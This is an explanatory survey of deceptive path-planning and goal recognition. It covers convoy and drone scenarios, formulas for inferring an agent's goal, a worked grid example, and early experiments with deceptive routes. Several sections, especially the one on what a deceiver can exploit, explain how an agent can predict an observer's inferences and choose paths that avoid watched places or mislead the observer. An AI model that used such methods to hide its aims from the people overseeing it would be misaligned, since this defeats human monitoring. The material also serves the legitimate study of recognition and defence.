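# Deceptive planning and goal recognition: how agents hide their aims from observers

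## Plans, observers and hidden goals

Goal recognition is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a partial record of its actions. In deceptive planning, an agent that expects to be watched looks for a way to reach its goal that keeps the observer wrong, or at least unsure, about that goal for as long as possible. Artificial intelligence researchers study both problems, mostly with software agents and robots that move across maps or work through small logistical tasks, and the two literatures share most of their mathematics.

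*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) illustrates the agent's problem with a convoy that escorts a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer tracks the convoy and plans to send an assassin once she knows the destination. The convoy's planner knows the destination and may take any route on the map. The shortest route may well reveal the destination soonest, so the planner has to weigh distance against secrecy.

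Recognition also has peaceful uses. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2023) lists helping elderly and disabled people, whose intentions a system has to guess before it can assist, alongside recognising what teammates are doing and what adversaries intend. Masters and Sardina note that some researchers prefer to call deceptive planning "privacy protection".

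### Plans and their costs

A path-planning domain is a map in the form of a graph, with a set N of nodes (the locations), a set E of edges that join pairs of nodes, and a function c that gives the cost of crossing each edge. For the convoy, the nodes might be road junctions and the costs might be kilometres. A path is a sequence of nodes, each joined to the next by an edge, and its cost is the sum of the costs of those edges. Adding a start s and a destination g to the domain makes a path-planning problem, and any path from s to g solves it. The *optimal cost* from one node to another, written optc(s, g), is the lowest cost of any path between them. The later methods for guessing an agent's goal work largely by comparing optimal costs.

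Classical planning covers tasks that involve more than movement. Its basic unit is the *fluent*, a fact about the environment that can change, such as "the parcel is in the truck". A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment; all others are false. Each action has a cost, preconditions, and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. An agent can apply an action only in a state where all its preconditions hold. To load a parcel, for example, the truck and the parcel must be at the same depot; loading adds "the parcel is in the truck" and deletes "the parcel is at the depot". A planning problem consists of a domain (the fluents and actions), an initial state and a goal, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower total cost.

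Path-planning is the special case in which only the agent's location changes. The general case is harder because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of fluents. Twenty independent fluents allow more than a million states (2²⁰), so a planner usually cannot build the whole state graph in advance and has to generate parts of it as it searches.

Both models assume that an action always has the same effect, but in a *Markov decision process* the effect can vary. *The Model-based Approach to Autonomous Behavior* (Geffner, 2010) describes the model using probabilities Pₐ(s′ | s), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent still sees which state it has reached, but it can no longer predict this, so a fixed list of actions is not enough. It needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state or, in some work, a probability for each action in every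 state. The cost of a policy is the expected cost of getting from the initial state to the goal. Many researchers write the same kind of model with rewards to maximise, discounted so that later rewards count for less. Geffner notes that simple transformations turn these discounted problems into equivalent ones with costs and a goal.

Uncertainty also affects the observer. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that it moves up when it tries to go right, an observer who sees only the robot's positions cannot tell whether it slipped or meant to go up.

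### The observer's problem and the agent's problem

In a goal-recognition problem, the observer has a model of the domain, the agent's starting point, a set G of *candidate goals*, a sequence O of observations and a prior probability for each candidate. The observations may have gaps; the observer may see the convoy at one junction and not again until three junctions later. The solution is a probability distribution over the candidates, P(g | O), and it is good if no candidate is more probable than the *real goal*, the one the agent will reach. Masters and Sardina assume equal priors, so each of the convoy's five possible destinations has a prior of one fifth.

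The deceptive planner has the same domain, start and candidate goals as the observer. Unlike the observer, it also has the real goal, gᵣ, and a model of the observer.

| | Goal recognition | Deceptive planning |
|---|---|---|
| Domain D and start s | given | given |
| Candidate goals G | given | given |
| Real goal gᵣ | unknown, but one of G | given |
| Observations O | given, perhaps with gaps | produced by the agent's own path |
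| Priors | given | part of the observer model |
| Observer model P | none needed: the recogniser is the observer | given |
| Solution | a probability for each goal in G | a path or plan that reaches gᵣ |

Any path from s to gᵣ solves the deceptive problem, so an ordinary path-planner could produce any of the solutions. Deceptive planning differs in how it scores them. For each point on a path, P gives the probability that the observer will assign to each candidate goal, and a path is better the less those probabilities favour gᵣ.

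Goal recognition is usually used to find an agent's true goal, but a deceptive planner uses it to predict what an observer will believe that goal to be. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) separates these two tasks, which the literature tends to run together, and notes that the observer's belief may be false. A recogniser that makes human mistakes is bad at finding the true goal, but it may be the right one for predicting what a human observer will believe. The paper uses stage magic as evidence that such mistakes are regular enough to predict. A magician can perform the same routine for one audience after another, knowing nothing personal about any of them, and rely on them all to draw the same wrong conclusion.

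This makes P the weak point of any claim that a plan deceives. Masters and Sardina use a particular recogniser as the observer in their experiments and make two simplifying assumptions. The observer is *naive*, meaning that she does not expect deception, and rational, meaning that she reads behaviour as a more or less efficient attempt to reach a goal. They think this is reasonable for a first or only encounter, but grant that an observer who met the same deceiver repeatedly would probably adapt. Price and colleagues leave P out of the problem statement so that their definition of a deceptive action does not depend on any one recogniser, though they still have to choose recognisers when they test their plans.

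Any observer who can see everything stops being deceived, at the latest, when the agent reaches its goal, because she sees it arrive and stay there. Masters and Sardina assume one further observation after the last move to show that the agent has stayed. Without it, an agent that stops would look the same as one passing through.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

Planning researchers took their vocabulary for deceptive strategies from J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who studied military deception and published *Cheating* (1982) under the joint name J. Barton Bowyer. Bell and Whaley describe deception as the "advantageous distortion of perceived reality" and divide it into hiding the real, or *dissimulation*, and showing the false, or *simulation*. The three forms of dissimulation are masking a thing, repackaging it and dazzling the observer, and the three forms of simulation are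 mimicking something real, inventing something new and decoying.

Dazzling and decoying carry over most directly to routes on a map. A deceiver uses dazzling when the observer already knows that something is going on and can only be confused about the details. Bell and Whaley's example is General Patton's move north to relieve Bastogne in 1944. His planners could not conceal that the Third Army was moving, so they sent movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of which was real. A convoy does much the same if it keeps to roads that suit several destinations equally well. In decoying, the deceiver draws attention to a false option, like a quarterback who looks left and runs right. A convoy can do this by heading for a *decoy goal*, a candidate destination where it does not intend to stop.

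Masters and Sardina defined simulation and dissimulation in terms of the probabilities an observer assigns to the candidate goals. Simulation occurs at a point on the path if some other candidate is more probable than the real goal, and dissimulation occurs if some other candidate is at least as probable. Every case of simulation is therefore also a case of dissimulation, which agrees with the claim in *Cheating* that all showing involves hiding.

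After successful simulation, the assassin waits for the convoy in the wrong place, whereas successful dissimulation leaves the observer not knowing where to send him. She may still guess correctly, with a one-in-five chance if all five destinations remain equally likely.

Whether hiding can occur without showing is less clear. *Cheating* holds that hiding almost never involves showing. In Whaley's general theory of deception, as Masters and colleagues report it, every strategic deception combines the two. They give the example of someone who hides coins in a jar and so also shows, by implication, that there is no money in the house. The probabilities are compatible with both views. Those for the convoy's five destinations must add up to one, so any probability the real goal loses goes to the other four. But it may be spread so thinly that none of the four overtakes the real goal, or that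 all five merely draw level, and then it is hard to say which false thing the observer has been shown.

### What counts as deception

Philosophers disagree about what "deceive" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition, which is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is also a success verb on this account, so someone who causes no false belief has at most attempted to deceive. The entry names several philosophers who allow inadvertent or mistaken deception. Many others use "mislead" for the wider class of cases, which includes causing a false belief unintentionally.

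Planning researchers have tended to define deception by behaviour. Price and colleagues find it awkward to apply belief and intention to machines, and point to a 2020 survey by Masters, Smith, Sonenberg and Kirley that calls an agent deceptive if its behaviour "has the potential to mislead". Part of the difficulty, according to IEEE Spectrum's article *AI Deception*, is that intent requires a theory of mind, meaning some grasp of oneself and of what others want and are likely to do. The behavioural view also appears outside engineering. *Cheating* counts the chameleon as a deceiver although it plans nothing, and the philosophical paper *Deception as Mimicry* defends a functional theory in which intentional deception is one case among others.

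Definitions of deception vary across the field, though. *Single Real Goal, Magnitude-Based Deceptive Path-Planning* quotes one that includes the phrase "conscious, planned intrusion of an illusion". A survey of deception by trained systems, also called *AI Deception* (2023), takes a position in between. It defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, without mentioning intent.

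The behavioural definition is too broad. A delivery robot with a faulty compass may wander towards the wrong house and mislead everyone on the street, but few people would say that it deceived them. The planners in this literature fit the stricter definition better than their designers' caution suggests, since a program that solves Masters and Sardina's problem contains a model of what an observer will conclude and chooses its path to produce a false or uncertain conclusion. Whether that amounts to intention is a question for philosophers of mind. The calculations do not depend on the answer, because they use only the path and the observer's probabilities.

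Researchers also disagree about whether ambiguity counts as deception. Suppose the convoy's observer assigns a probability of one fifth to each of five destinations. She does not know where it is going, but she holds no false belief. Masters and Sardina call a step *truthful* only if the real goal is more probable than every other candidate, so a tie counts as deceptive. Price and colleagues instead consider an action essentially truthful if it leaves the observer correctly believing that the real goal is one of several, however much it confuses her.

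Philosophers have had the same argument. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as "negative" deception, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that this only leaves the person ignorant. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is different from thinking it is Riga. Price and colleagues seem to have the better case on the ordinary meaning of "deception". The label hardly matters to the VIP, because an observer's ignorance may protect her nearly as well as a false belief, and ignorance is usually all that work on privacy requires. But the choice of definition changes which paths researchers score as deceptive, so results from the two camps should be compared with care.

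### Three paths on a grid

A small map illustrates these differences. It is a grid of 63 cells, with columns 0 to 8 and rows 0 to 6. The grid is *four-connected*, meaning the agent can move one cell left, right, up or down, but not diagonally. Each move costs 1. Cells are written as (column, row), and the agent starts at (4,0), in the middle of the bottom row. The real goal is the top-right corner, (8,6), and the decoy goal is the top-left corner, (0,6). The observer knows the map, the start and both candidate goals, gives each goal a prior probability of one half, and sees every cell the agent enters.

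The layout is symmetrical, so the start favours neither goal. The shortest path to each goal takes 10 moves, four sideways and six up, in any order. This gives 210 shortest paths to the real goal alone. Two of them appear here, along with one longer path.

| Path | Moves | Turns at | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right 4, up 6 | (8,0) | 10 |
| B | up 6, right 4 | (4,6) | 10 |
| C | left 4, up 6, right 8 | (0,0) and (0,6) | 18 |

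Paths A and B contain the same ten moves in a different order, so they have the same cost even if one reveals more than the other. Path C passes through the decoy goal after ten moves, and its cost is 8 above the minimum. Readers will probably guess that C hides the real goal best of the three, but testing that guess about the observer, and deciding whether the detour is worth the extra cost, requires a formula for P.

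## Inferring goals from actions, 1978–2017

A formula for P that suits a map like this one dates from 2017. Its main ideas and most of its assumptions about the observer come from older work on *plan recognition*, the wider problem of inferring an agent's whole plan as well as its goal.

### Matching actions to stored plans

Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, presented BELIEVER, a program that was also a psychological theory of how people understand what others are doing. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, describes one of the experiments behind it. Subjects read a list of someone's actions and, at certain points, summarised what the person was trying to do. They gave a single answer even when the actions fitted several. If they lacked details, they gave a vague answer, such as that the person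 was getting something to eat, and replaced it when a later action contradicted it.

BELIEVER worked similarly. Its designers gave it a set of plans, each a graph of actions with links wherever one action creates the conditions another needs. The program matched each new action to a place in the graph and rejected the hypothesis if the action broke a required relation. It was then supposed to generate possible revisions and choose one, but Schmidt and colleagues never defined how it should choose. Most later recognisers have kept many hypotheses at once and discarded some as evidence came in. That may be the better method for a program, but it is not how the subjects behaved, which matters when the observer is a person.

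Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, formalised the matching in logic. His recogniser has a hierarchy of events, some of which are ends in themselves and others only steps. In a small example, the ends are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting consists of getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbery consists of getting a gun and going to a bank. An observer who sees someone get a gun can deduce nothing about the person's goal from the hierarchy alone, because people might also get guns for ends it doesn't list. Kautz therefore assumes that the hierarchy is complete, so that every step belongs to one of the listed ends. The observer can then conclude that the person is hunting or robbing a bank.

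If the person then goes to a bank, the two actions could still be parts of separate plans to go hunting and cash a cheque. Kautz's second assumption is that the observer prefers the explanation with the fewest goals. A robbery explains both actions with one goal, so she concludes that it is a robbery. If she knows that it isn't one, she no longer applies the assumption and infers the two separate plans instead.

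Kautz's logic cannot take into account that hunters sometimes stop at banks or that robberies are rare, though he granted that a probabilistic approach could. Charniak and Goldman (1991) supplied such an approach in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*. Their program applies a set of rules to a store of facts to build a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, and then looks for the most probable plans. In an earlier paper, *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, they had noticed that people jump to conclusions more readily about stories than about life, presumably because readers assume that an author mentions a gun for a reason. They traced the difference to one parameter of the network.

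Both approaches require someone to have written the plans down. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner 2016, written in 2009) describes the usual form of a *plan library* as a graph in which each task has one or more methods, and each method breaks the task into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. Ramírez and Geffner built four libraries for simulated football teams, covering two kinds of attack, fighting back and falling back. One library could account for a player who runs forward and kicks, but none could account for a player who runs forward, turns to another player and kicks, or for five kicks in a row.

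A team whose play matches nothing in the library still has a goal, but the library's author did not think of that way of pursuing it. Kautz acknowledged this limit, writing that his method suits domains where a designer can list in advance every way of achieving a goal, so that the behaviour to be recognised is stereotypical. Letting the program assemble new plans from the preconditions and effects of actions would have given it infinitely many to consider, and he put that off until someone found a way to control the search. The restriction is severe for an observer of the convoy. Even the small grid has 210 shortest paths to one goal and any number of longer ones, and a convoy that wants to mislead has good reason to take a route that is not in the library.

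### Inverse planning

In 2009, two groups working independently replaced the observer's plan library with a model of the effects of actions, and derived the agent's likely plans from that model.

The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum wanted to explain how people infer goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) starts from a *principle of rationality*, the expectation that agents plan more or less efficiently, given their beliefs about the world. A movement that would be an inefficient way to reach a goal is therefore evidence against that goal. Planners choose actions to reach a goal, and inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from those actions. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) had already tested several models of this kind in two experiments on the judgements people make during and after an action.

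Ramírez and Geffner, in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), set out the calculation. The agent acts in a Markov decision process, and both the agent and the observer can see its state. For each candidate goal G, the observer computes Q_G(s, a), the expected cost of reaching G from state s if the agent starts with action a and does its best from then on. She assumes that the agent prefers cheaper actions but sometimes slips:

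P(a | s, G) ∝ exp(−β · Q_G(s, a))

The constant β, which is positive, sets how reliable the agent is. With a large β it nearly always takes the best action, and with a β close to zero it acts almost at random. Multiplying these probabilities along the observed sequence gives the likelihood P(O | G), apart from factors for the chance effects of actions, which are the same for every goal and cancel. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

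P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) · P(G)

The first move of path A on the grid shows the effect. The path cost to the real goal is 10 if the agent starts by moving right or up, and 12 if it starts by moving left. With β = 1, an agent heading for the real goal moves right with probability 0.47, up with probability 0.47 and left with probability 0.06. For an agent heading for the decoy goal, the probabilities of left and right are swapped. A first step right therefore raises the probability of the real goal from 0.5 to 0.47/(0.47 + 0.06), or about 0.88, while a first step up leaves it at 0.5.

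The method requires the expected cost from every state to every goal, which is practical to compute for a maze but not for a large planning problem. It also requires a complete record, because an action is evidence only if the observer knows the state in which the agent chose it. Ramírez and Geffner's 2011 paper relaxes the second requirement. A program simulates many runs of an agent pursuing each goal, and the likelihood for that goal is the share of its runs that contain the observed actions in the right order.

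The same paper allows for an agent that cannot see everything. In its example, a man is looking for item A, item B or both in three drawers, and he sometimes overlooks an item. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6, and item B with probability 0.1. The observer sees him open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again. The second look makes sense if he thinks he missed something. The recogniser assigns a probability of 0.53 to his looking for item A alone, 0.31 to item B alone and 0.16 to both.

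### Recognition by planner

Classical planners had become fast, and in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) sought to use them to infer an agent's goal from its actions. They said that a plan satisfies the observations if it contains every observed action in the order observed, even if other actions come in between. For example, the plan a, b, c, d, e, a satisfies the observations b, d, a, but not b, d, c. The recogniser keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it satisfies the observations and discards it otherwise.

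A planner cannot take observations as an input, so Ramírez and Geffner *compile* them into the problem, rewriting it so that the observations become ordinary goals. In their example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. The recogniser adds two fluents to the domain, one to record that each observed move has been made. It also adds a copy of each observed action, which does what the original does and makes the corresponding fluent true. The second copy has the first fluent as a precondition, which keeps the moves in order. If both fluents are added to the goal, any plan that reaches the goal has to include both observed moves.

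The planner then finds the optimal cost of each candidate goal twice, with and without the extra fluents. Equal costs mean the agent could have made the observed moves as part of an optimal plan for that goal. Rooms I and K pass this test, but room C fails because no shortest route to it includes both moves. In another example, the agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes 14 actions, but only "tray" still takes 14 when the plan must include the observed actions.

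Ramírez and Geffner tested the idea on 2,447 problems from four domains: spelling words with blocks, navigating a graph, fetching keys in a grid, and delivering packages. The observations were between 10% and 100% of the actions in an optimal plan. The block domain had about 20 candidate words. Observing 10% of the actions narrowed these to about 10 on average, and observing half narrowed them to about two. The exact method was slow, so they also tried an approximation that uses only a planner's quick estimate of plan cost and does no search. It ran between about 1,200 and 7,100 times as fast. On graph navigation it kept exactly the same goals as the exact method once it had 30% of the actions, while in the block domain its agreement with the exact method ranged from about 74% to 94%.

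The recogniser discards a goal as soon as the agent takes a step that is not on a shortest path to it. On path C, it would discard the real goal, in the top-right corner, at the agent's first step to the left. It would keep the decoy goal until the agent reached it and moved on, then discard that too, leaving the observer with no candidates. Ramírez and Geffner saw that filtering goals was cruder than weighing them, and suggested weighing each goal by the extra cost of including the observations, calculated as the cost with the fluents minus the cost without them.

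### From a filter to probabilities

A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner used a slightly different weight, based on comparing the optimal plan that complies with the observations with the optimal plan that does not.

Their new compilation needs no copies of actions. The first observed action gets an extra effect that makes a fluent p₁ true. The second makes p₂ true, but only if p₁ is true already, and so on to the last, pₖ. At the end of any plan, pₖ is true exactly when the plan has included all the observations in order. Asking an ordinary planner to achieve G and pₖ gives the complying cost, c(G, O), and asking it to achieve G while leaving pₖ false gives the non-complying cost, c(G, not O). The difference between them is the *cost difference*:

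Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

The next step turns this number into a likelihood. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the probability of complying is proportional to exp(−β · c(G, O)) and the probability of not complying to exp(−β · c(G, not O)). The agent must do one or the other, so the two add up to one, and dividing the first by their sum leaves

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ(G, O)))

This is the logistic function. If performing the observed actions costs the agent the same as avoiding them, Δ is zero and the likelihood is one half. If performing them costs more, as in a detour, Δ is positive and the likelihood falls towards zero. If performing them costs less, Δ is negative and the likelihood rises towards one. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors as before. For the first move of path A, Δ is 0 for the real goal and 2 for the decoy goal. With β = 1, the likelihoods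 are 0.5 and 0.12, and the real goal's posterior is 0.81, compared with 0.88 under inverse planning.

An example that Ramírez and Geffner call the noisy walk shows the gain over the 2009 version. An agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid with six candidate goals, A to F, and diagonal moves that cost √2. Its path fits no optimal plan for any of the goals, so the older recogniser would discard all six, while the newer one ranks them. After six steps, reaching A costs about 11.2 if the plan complies with the observations and 8.1 if it does not, a difference of 3.2, while the difference for C is only 0.8. With β = 1, the observed steps are about seven and a half times as likely for an agent bound for C as for one bound for A. By step 11 the recogniser identifies E, the agent's actual goal.

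The likelihood is an approximation. P(O | G) should be the sum of the probabilities of all plans for G that contain the observations, but the formula uses only the optimal plan that contains them and the optimal plan that does not. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four equally good plans, only one of which contains the observed actions. A plan without those actions should be three times as likely as a plan with them, but the formula treats the two as equally likely. They defend the approximation for cases where better plans are much more likely than worse ones and both optimal plans are unique. On a grid with hundreds of tied paths, the optimal plans are rarely unique.

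Ramírez and Geffner tested the recogniser on six domains, with observations that made up 10% to 100% of a hidden plan. In the table, a hit means the real goal was among the goals the recogniser ranked first, and the number in brackets is how many goals, on average, shared first place. The optimal planner always finds the lowest-cost plan, while the greedy planner stops at the first plan it finds.

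| Domain | Candidate goals | Optimal planner, 10% observed | Optimal planner, 50% observed | Time at 50% | Greedy planner, 50% observed | Time at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling with blocks | 20 | 100% (6) | 100% (2.2) | 1,423 s | 54% (1.2) | 53 s |
| Keys in a grid | 7.5 on average | 75% (1.4) | 100% (1) | 203 s | 100% (1) | 9 s |
| Network intrusion | 15 | 100% (1.8) | 100% (1) | 104 s | 100% (1) | 4 s |
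| Package delivery | 10 | 90% (2.3) | 100% (1.2) | 813 s | 100% (1.2) | 5 s |
| Student on a campus | 2 | 93% (1.3) | 100% (1) | 1 s | 80% (1.1) | 1 s |
| Cooking a meal | 3 | 88% (1.3) | 100% (1.3) | 219 s | 100% (1.3) | 1 s |

Accuracy is high once the observer has seen half the actions, though the rows average only 15 problems each and the perfect score for blocks at 10% counts a six-way tie as a success. Some of the early misses are reasonable. If the real goal can be reached optimally without the observed actions but another goal cannot, those actions are stronger evidence for the other goal, which therefore ranks higher. Running time is the larger problem, because the recogniser has to solve two planning problems for every candidate goal and start again whenever the observer sees something new. Later recognisers were designed to reduce this work.

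### A formula for maps

Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), found that most of this work is unnecessary if the agent is only moving across a map. Here the observations are nodes where the observer has seen the agent, and a path complies if it visits them in order. In their notation, the 2010 cost difference for a goal g is

optc(s, O, g) − optc¬(s, O, g)

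where the first term is the optimal cost from the start s to g by way of the observed nodes, and the second is the cost of the cheapest path that does not comply.

The second term is awkward to compute because ordinary path-planners cannot search for a path that avoids a sequence of nodes. Masters and Sardina replace it with optc(s, g), the optimal cost from the start to the goal, ignoring the observations. This changes the result only if every optimal path to g passes through all the observed nodes. If the agent has left every optimal path, no optimal path complies with the observations, so the cheapest non-complying path is an optimal one and costs optc(s, g). The same is true if the agent has kept to one optimal path but another misses at least one observed node.

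The first term splits into the cost of getting from the start through the observed nodes to n, the latest of them, and the optimal cost from n to g. The agent has already made the first part of that journey, and its cost is the same whichever goal the agent has in mind. Subtracting it from every goal's score leaves the gaps between the scores unchanged, so the ranking does not change either. What remains is

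cost difference = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g)

The observer can rank the agent's possible goals from its starting point and current location, without knowing its route, so she can work out the ranking for every node on the map before anyone sets off. Masters and Sardina compare the result to a heat map. Airport guards could watch only the places where a particular gate becomes the likeliest destination, instead of following a passenger through the terminal.

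Masters and Sardina's ranking can differ from the 2010 one only when every optimal path to one goal passes through all the observed nodes and those nodes also lie on an optimal path to another goal. Ramírez and Geffner had described such a case when they rejected the simpler subtraction that Masters and Sardina revived. An agent that cannot move diagonally starts straight up a grid towards three goals, L, M and R, with M directly above the start. Moving up can begin an optimal path to any of the three, but the only optimal path to M is straight up. Under the 2010 formula, M has a cost difference of −2 and the other two have 0, so M ranks first. Masters and Sardina's formulas give each goal a probability of 0.333. When their program used the older formula, it gave M 0.342 and the others 0.329 each. These figures imply a β of about 0.04; with β = 1, M would have scored 0.47.

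Ramírez and Geffner prefer M because it predicts the observed move better. Masters and Sardina reply that this advantage vanishes as soon as M has a second optimal path. On one of their maps, one goal has two optimal paths and another has 3,003, yet the 2010 formula rates the two goals as equally likely. Their reply is convincing for grids, and they found no exceptions in their randomly generated problems. Exceptions may be more common on a road network, where distances in kilometres seldom tie and a motorway can be the only shortest route to several cities. On the running grid, an exception cannot arise before the agent reaches a goal, because each goal has two shortest paths that meet only at their ends.

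Masters and Sardina tested the formulas on maps from computer games and on layouts of connected rooms. For agents on suboptimal paths, the 2010 formula took between 4.5 and 19 times as long as the simpler subtraction, and the two gave identical probabilities in every case. The single-node formula always ranked the same goal first or joint first, but its probabilities were usually different, by a wide margin in some room layouts.

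The 2010 formula returned no answer in a maze with only one path to the goal, because there is no non-complying path and the cost difference is minus infinity. Masters and Sardina count this against the formula. It looks more like an arithmetic fault in the program, since the logistic function has a limit of one there.

### The grid at (2,6)

The odd probabilities are easy to reproduce on the running grid. Suppose the observer sees the agent at (2,6), in the top row, two cells from the decoy goal and six from the real one. Both goals are 10 moves from the start, so the cost differences are

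real goal: 6 − 10 = −4
decoy goal: 2 − 10 = −8

The decoy has the lower figure, so the observer judges it the likelier goal. With β = 1, the logistic function turns −4 into 0.9820 and −8 into 0.9997. Dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 0.496 for the real goal and 0.504 for the decoy, so a gap of four moves produces a difference of less than one percentage point.

The logistic function is almost flat at that end of its range. The single-node formula subtracts the whole cost of the journey so far, which pushes the scores down to where large differences hardly show. Masters and Sardina noticed the effect on long paths and corrected it by adding a large constant to every score. The constant has no effect on the ranking, but it has a large effect on the probabilities:

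| Scoring at (2,6), with β = 1 | Real goal: score | Decoy goal: score | Real goal: probability | Decoy goal: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-node formula | −4 | −8 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| Single-node formula plus 100 | 96 | 92 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 2010 formula, agent came directly (8 moves) | 4 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.965 |
| 2010 formula, agent on path C (12 moves) | 8 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

In all four rows the decoy ranks first by a gap of four moves, yet the observer's belief in it ranges from near indifference to near certainty. A claim that an observer believes the decoy "slightly" or "strongly" therefore means little without the exact formula, the value of β and any constant. Claims about which goal she ranks first are much safer.

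The last row also shows a weakness unrelated to the arithmetic. On path C, the agent reaches (2,6) after touching the decoy goal and turning back towards the real one. A person who had watched this would probably change her mind about the agent's goal. The recogniser ranks the goals as if the agent were still on its way to the decoy, because it scores only the cost of finishing the journey from the current position. The 2010 formula includes the route already taken but gives the same ranking, because the wasted moves count equally against both goals.

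### What a deceiver can exploit

These recognisers treat every detour as evidence against the goal it delays. An agent that is willing to take a detour can therefore push its real goal down the ranking whenever it likes. Lowering β means the observer expects a less efficient agent. This makes her less confident, but with equal priors it never changes which goal she ranks first. At (2,6) she would favour the decoy whatever the value of β.

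The agent can also predict the observer's mistakes exactly, because the heat map depends on the layout, the start and the candidate goals, and a deceptive planner knows all three. Guards can use the map to decide where to watch, and an intruder can use it to plan a path that avoids those places for as long as possible.

This works because the observer and the agent share a model, an assumption that goes back to the plan libraries. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) describes how designers assumed every agent's planning knowledge was valid and complete, so that one library could serve for all of them. In Ramírez and Geffner's 2011 paper, the agent and the observer share everything except the agent's goal. If the convoy's planner knows that a bridge is closed and the observer does not, the most efficient route will look to her like a detour and may suggest the wrong city,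 even if the convoy isn't trying to deceive her. The convoy can also mislead her deliberately by taking a short cut she doesn't know about.

The observer's list of possible goals is fixed. Her probabilities must add up to one across that list, so if the agent is heading for a goal that is not on it, she will divide all her belief among the wrong goals. Deceptive planning, as Masters and Sardina define it, keeps the real goal on the list, so the agent cannot mislead her this way. The agent can still learn from the list which decoys she will take seriously.

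The observer also does not consider whether the agent knows that she is watching. Researchers on plan recognition distinguish *keyhole recognition*, in which the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to her, from *intended recognition*, in which it tries to make its plan clear. In a footnote, Blaylock mentions a third case, in which the agent tries to thwart recognition, and adds that very little research had dealt with it by 2001. The formulas of 2009 to 2017 are for keyhole recognition. Their likelihoods allow for an agent that is efficient or clumsy, but not for one that chooses its actions for how they will look. Ramírez and Geffner's tests drew the hidden plans from optimal behaviour in four of the six domains and from suboptimal behaviour in the other two. None of the simulated agents was trying to mislead anyone, so the hit rates do not show how well the recogniser would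 perform against one that was.

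## The first deceptive robots, 2005–2015

While planning researchers were testing their goal recognisers on agents that weren't hiding their goals, a few roboticists and psychologists were studying deceptive agents. They had no common definition of the problem, and most worked without a goal recogniser. Each group made its own assumptions about what an observer would notice and conclude.

### Random routes and crooked ones

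Root, De Mot and Feron (2005), in *Randomized Path Planning with Deceptive Strategies*, considered an army that sends drones to check a road before its convoy uses it. Lookouts in the city see the drones and report to a headquarters, which tries to work out where to lay an ambush. Headquarters already knows where the convoy will start and finish, but not which route it will take. The army cannot hide the drones, so it has to fly them in a way that does not reveal the route.

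The flight-planning program cuts the convoy's route and some decoy routes into fragments of random length, assigns the fragments to the drones at random, and shuffles their order. It generates thousands of these plans and scores each one by the correlation between how far along a route a sighting occurs and when it occurs. A correlation near 1 means the drones are covering the route from start to finish, and one near −1 means they are covering it backwards. Either would be a clue, so the program picks the plan whose correlations are closest to zero, averaged over the real route and the decoys. In an example with two drones and a 20-kilometre route, ten seconds of computing produced 665,811 plans. Of these, 6,279 met the limits on flight time and spacing, and the best had a correlation of 0.19.

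Root and colleagues also flew two small autonomous helicopters along routes from the program, which showed that it was fast enough for real use, but nobody played the part of headquarters. The argument that random flights are the best strategy builds on game theory by Hespanha and colleagues and rests on a diagram with four roads. The claim that even complete reports would not reveal the route rests on the correlation, which is a narrow test. The program ensures that a drone covers every stretch of the real route, but it includes each decoy fragment only with a set probability. Unless that probability is one, an observer who knew the method could ignore the order of the flights and look for the route with no gaps.

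In *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*, Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson (2006) asked 25 graduate students to draw routes on paper, and excluded two whose answers were illegible. Each sheet showed a starting point and three circles, one of them marked as the target. On some sheets, the students drew the route they would normally take. On others, they were told to be creative and draw a route that reached the target without revealing it to a surveillance system.

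Three researchers coded the drawings for 38 features of the line's shape, such as sudden turns, U-turns and loops around a decoy. One drawing can have many of these features, so they are not 38 separate strategies. The students most often began by moving away from the target, in 72% to 80% of the deceptive drawings, depending on the layout. Sudden turns appeared in 57% to 69%. In three of the four layouts, at least two thirds of the drawings used both decoys, but in the layout with obstacles, a third did.

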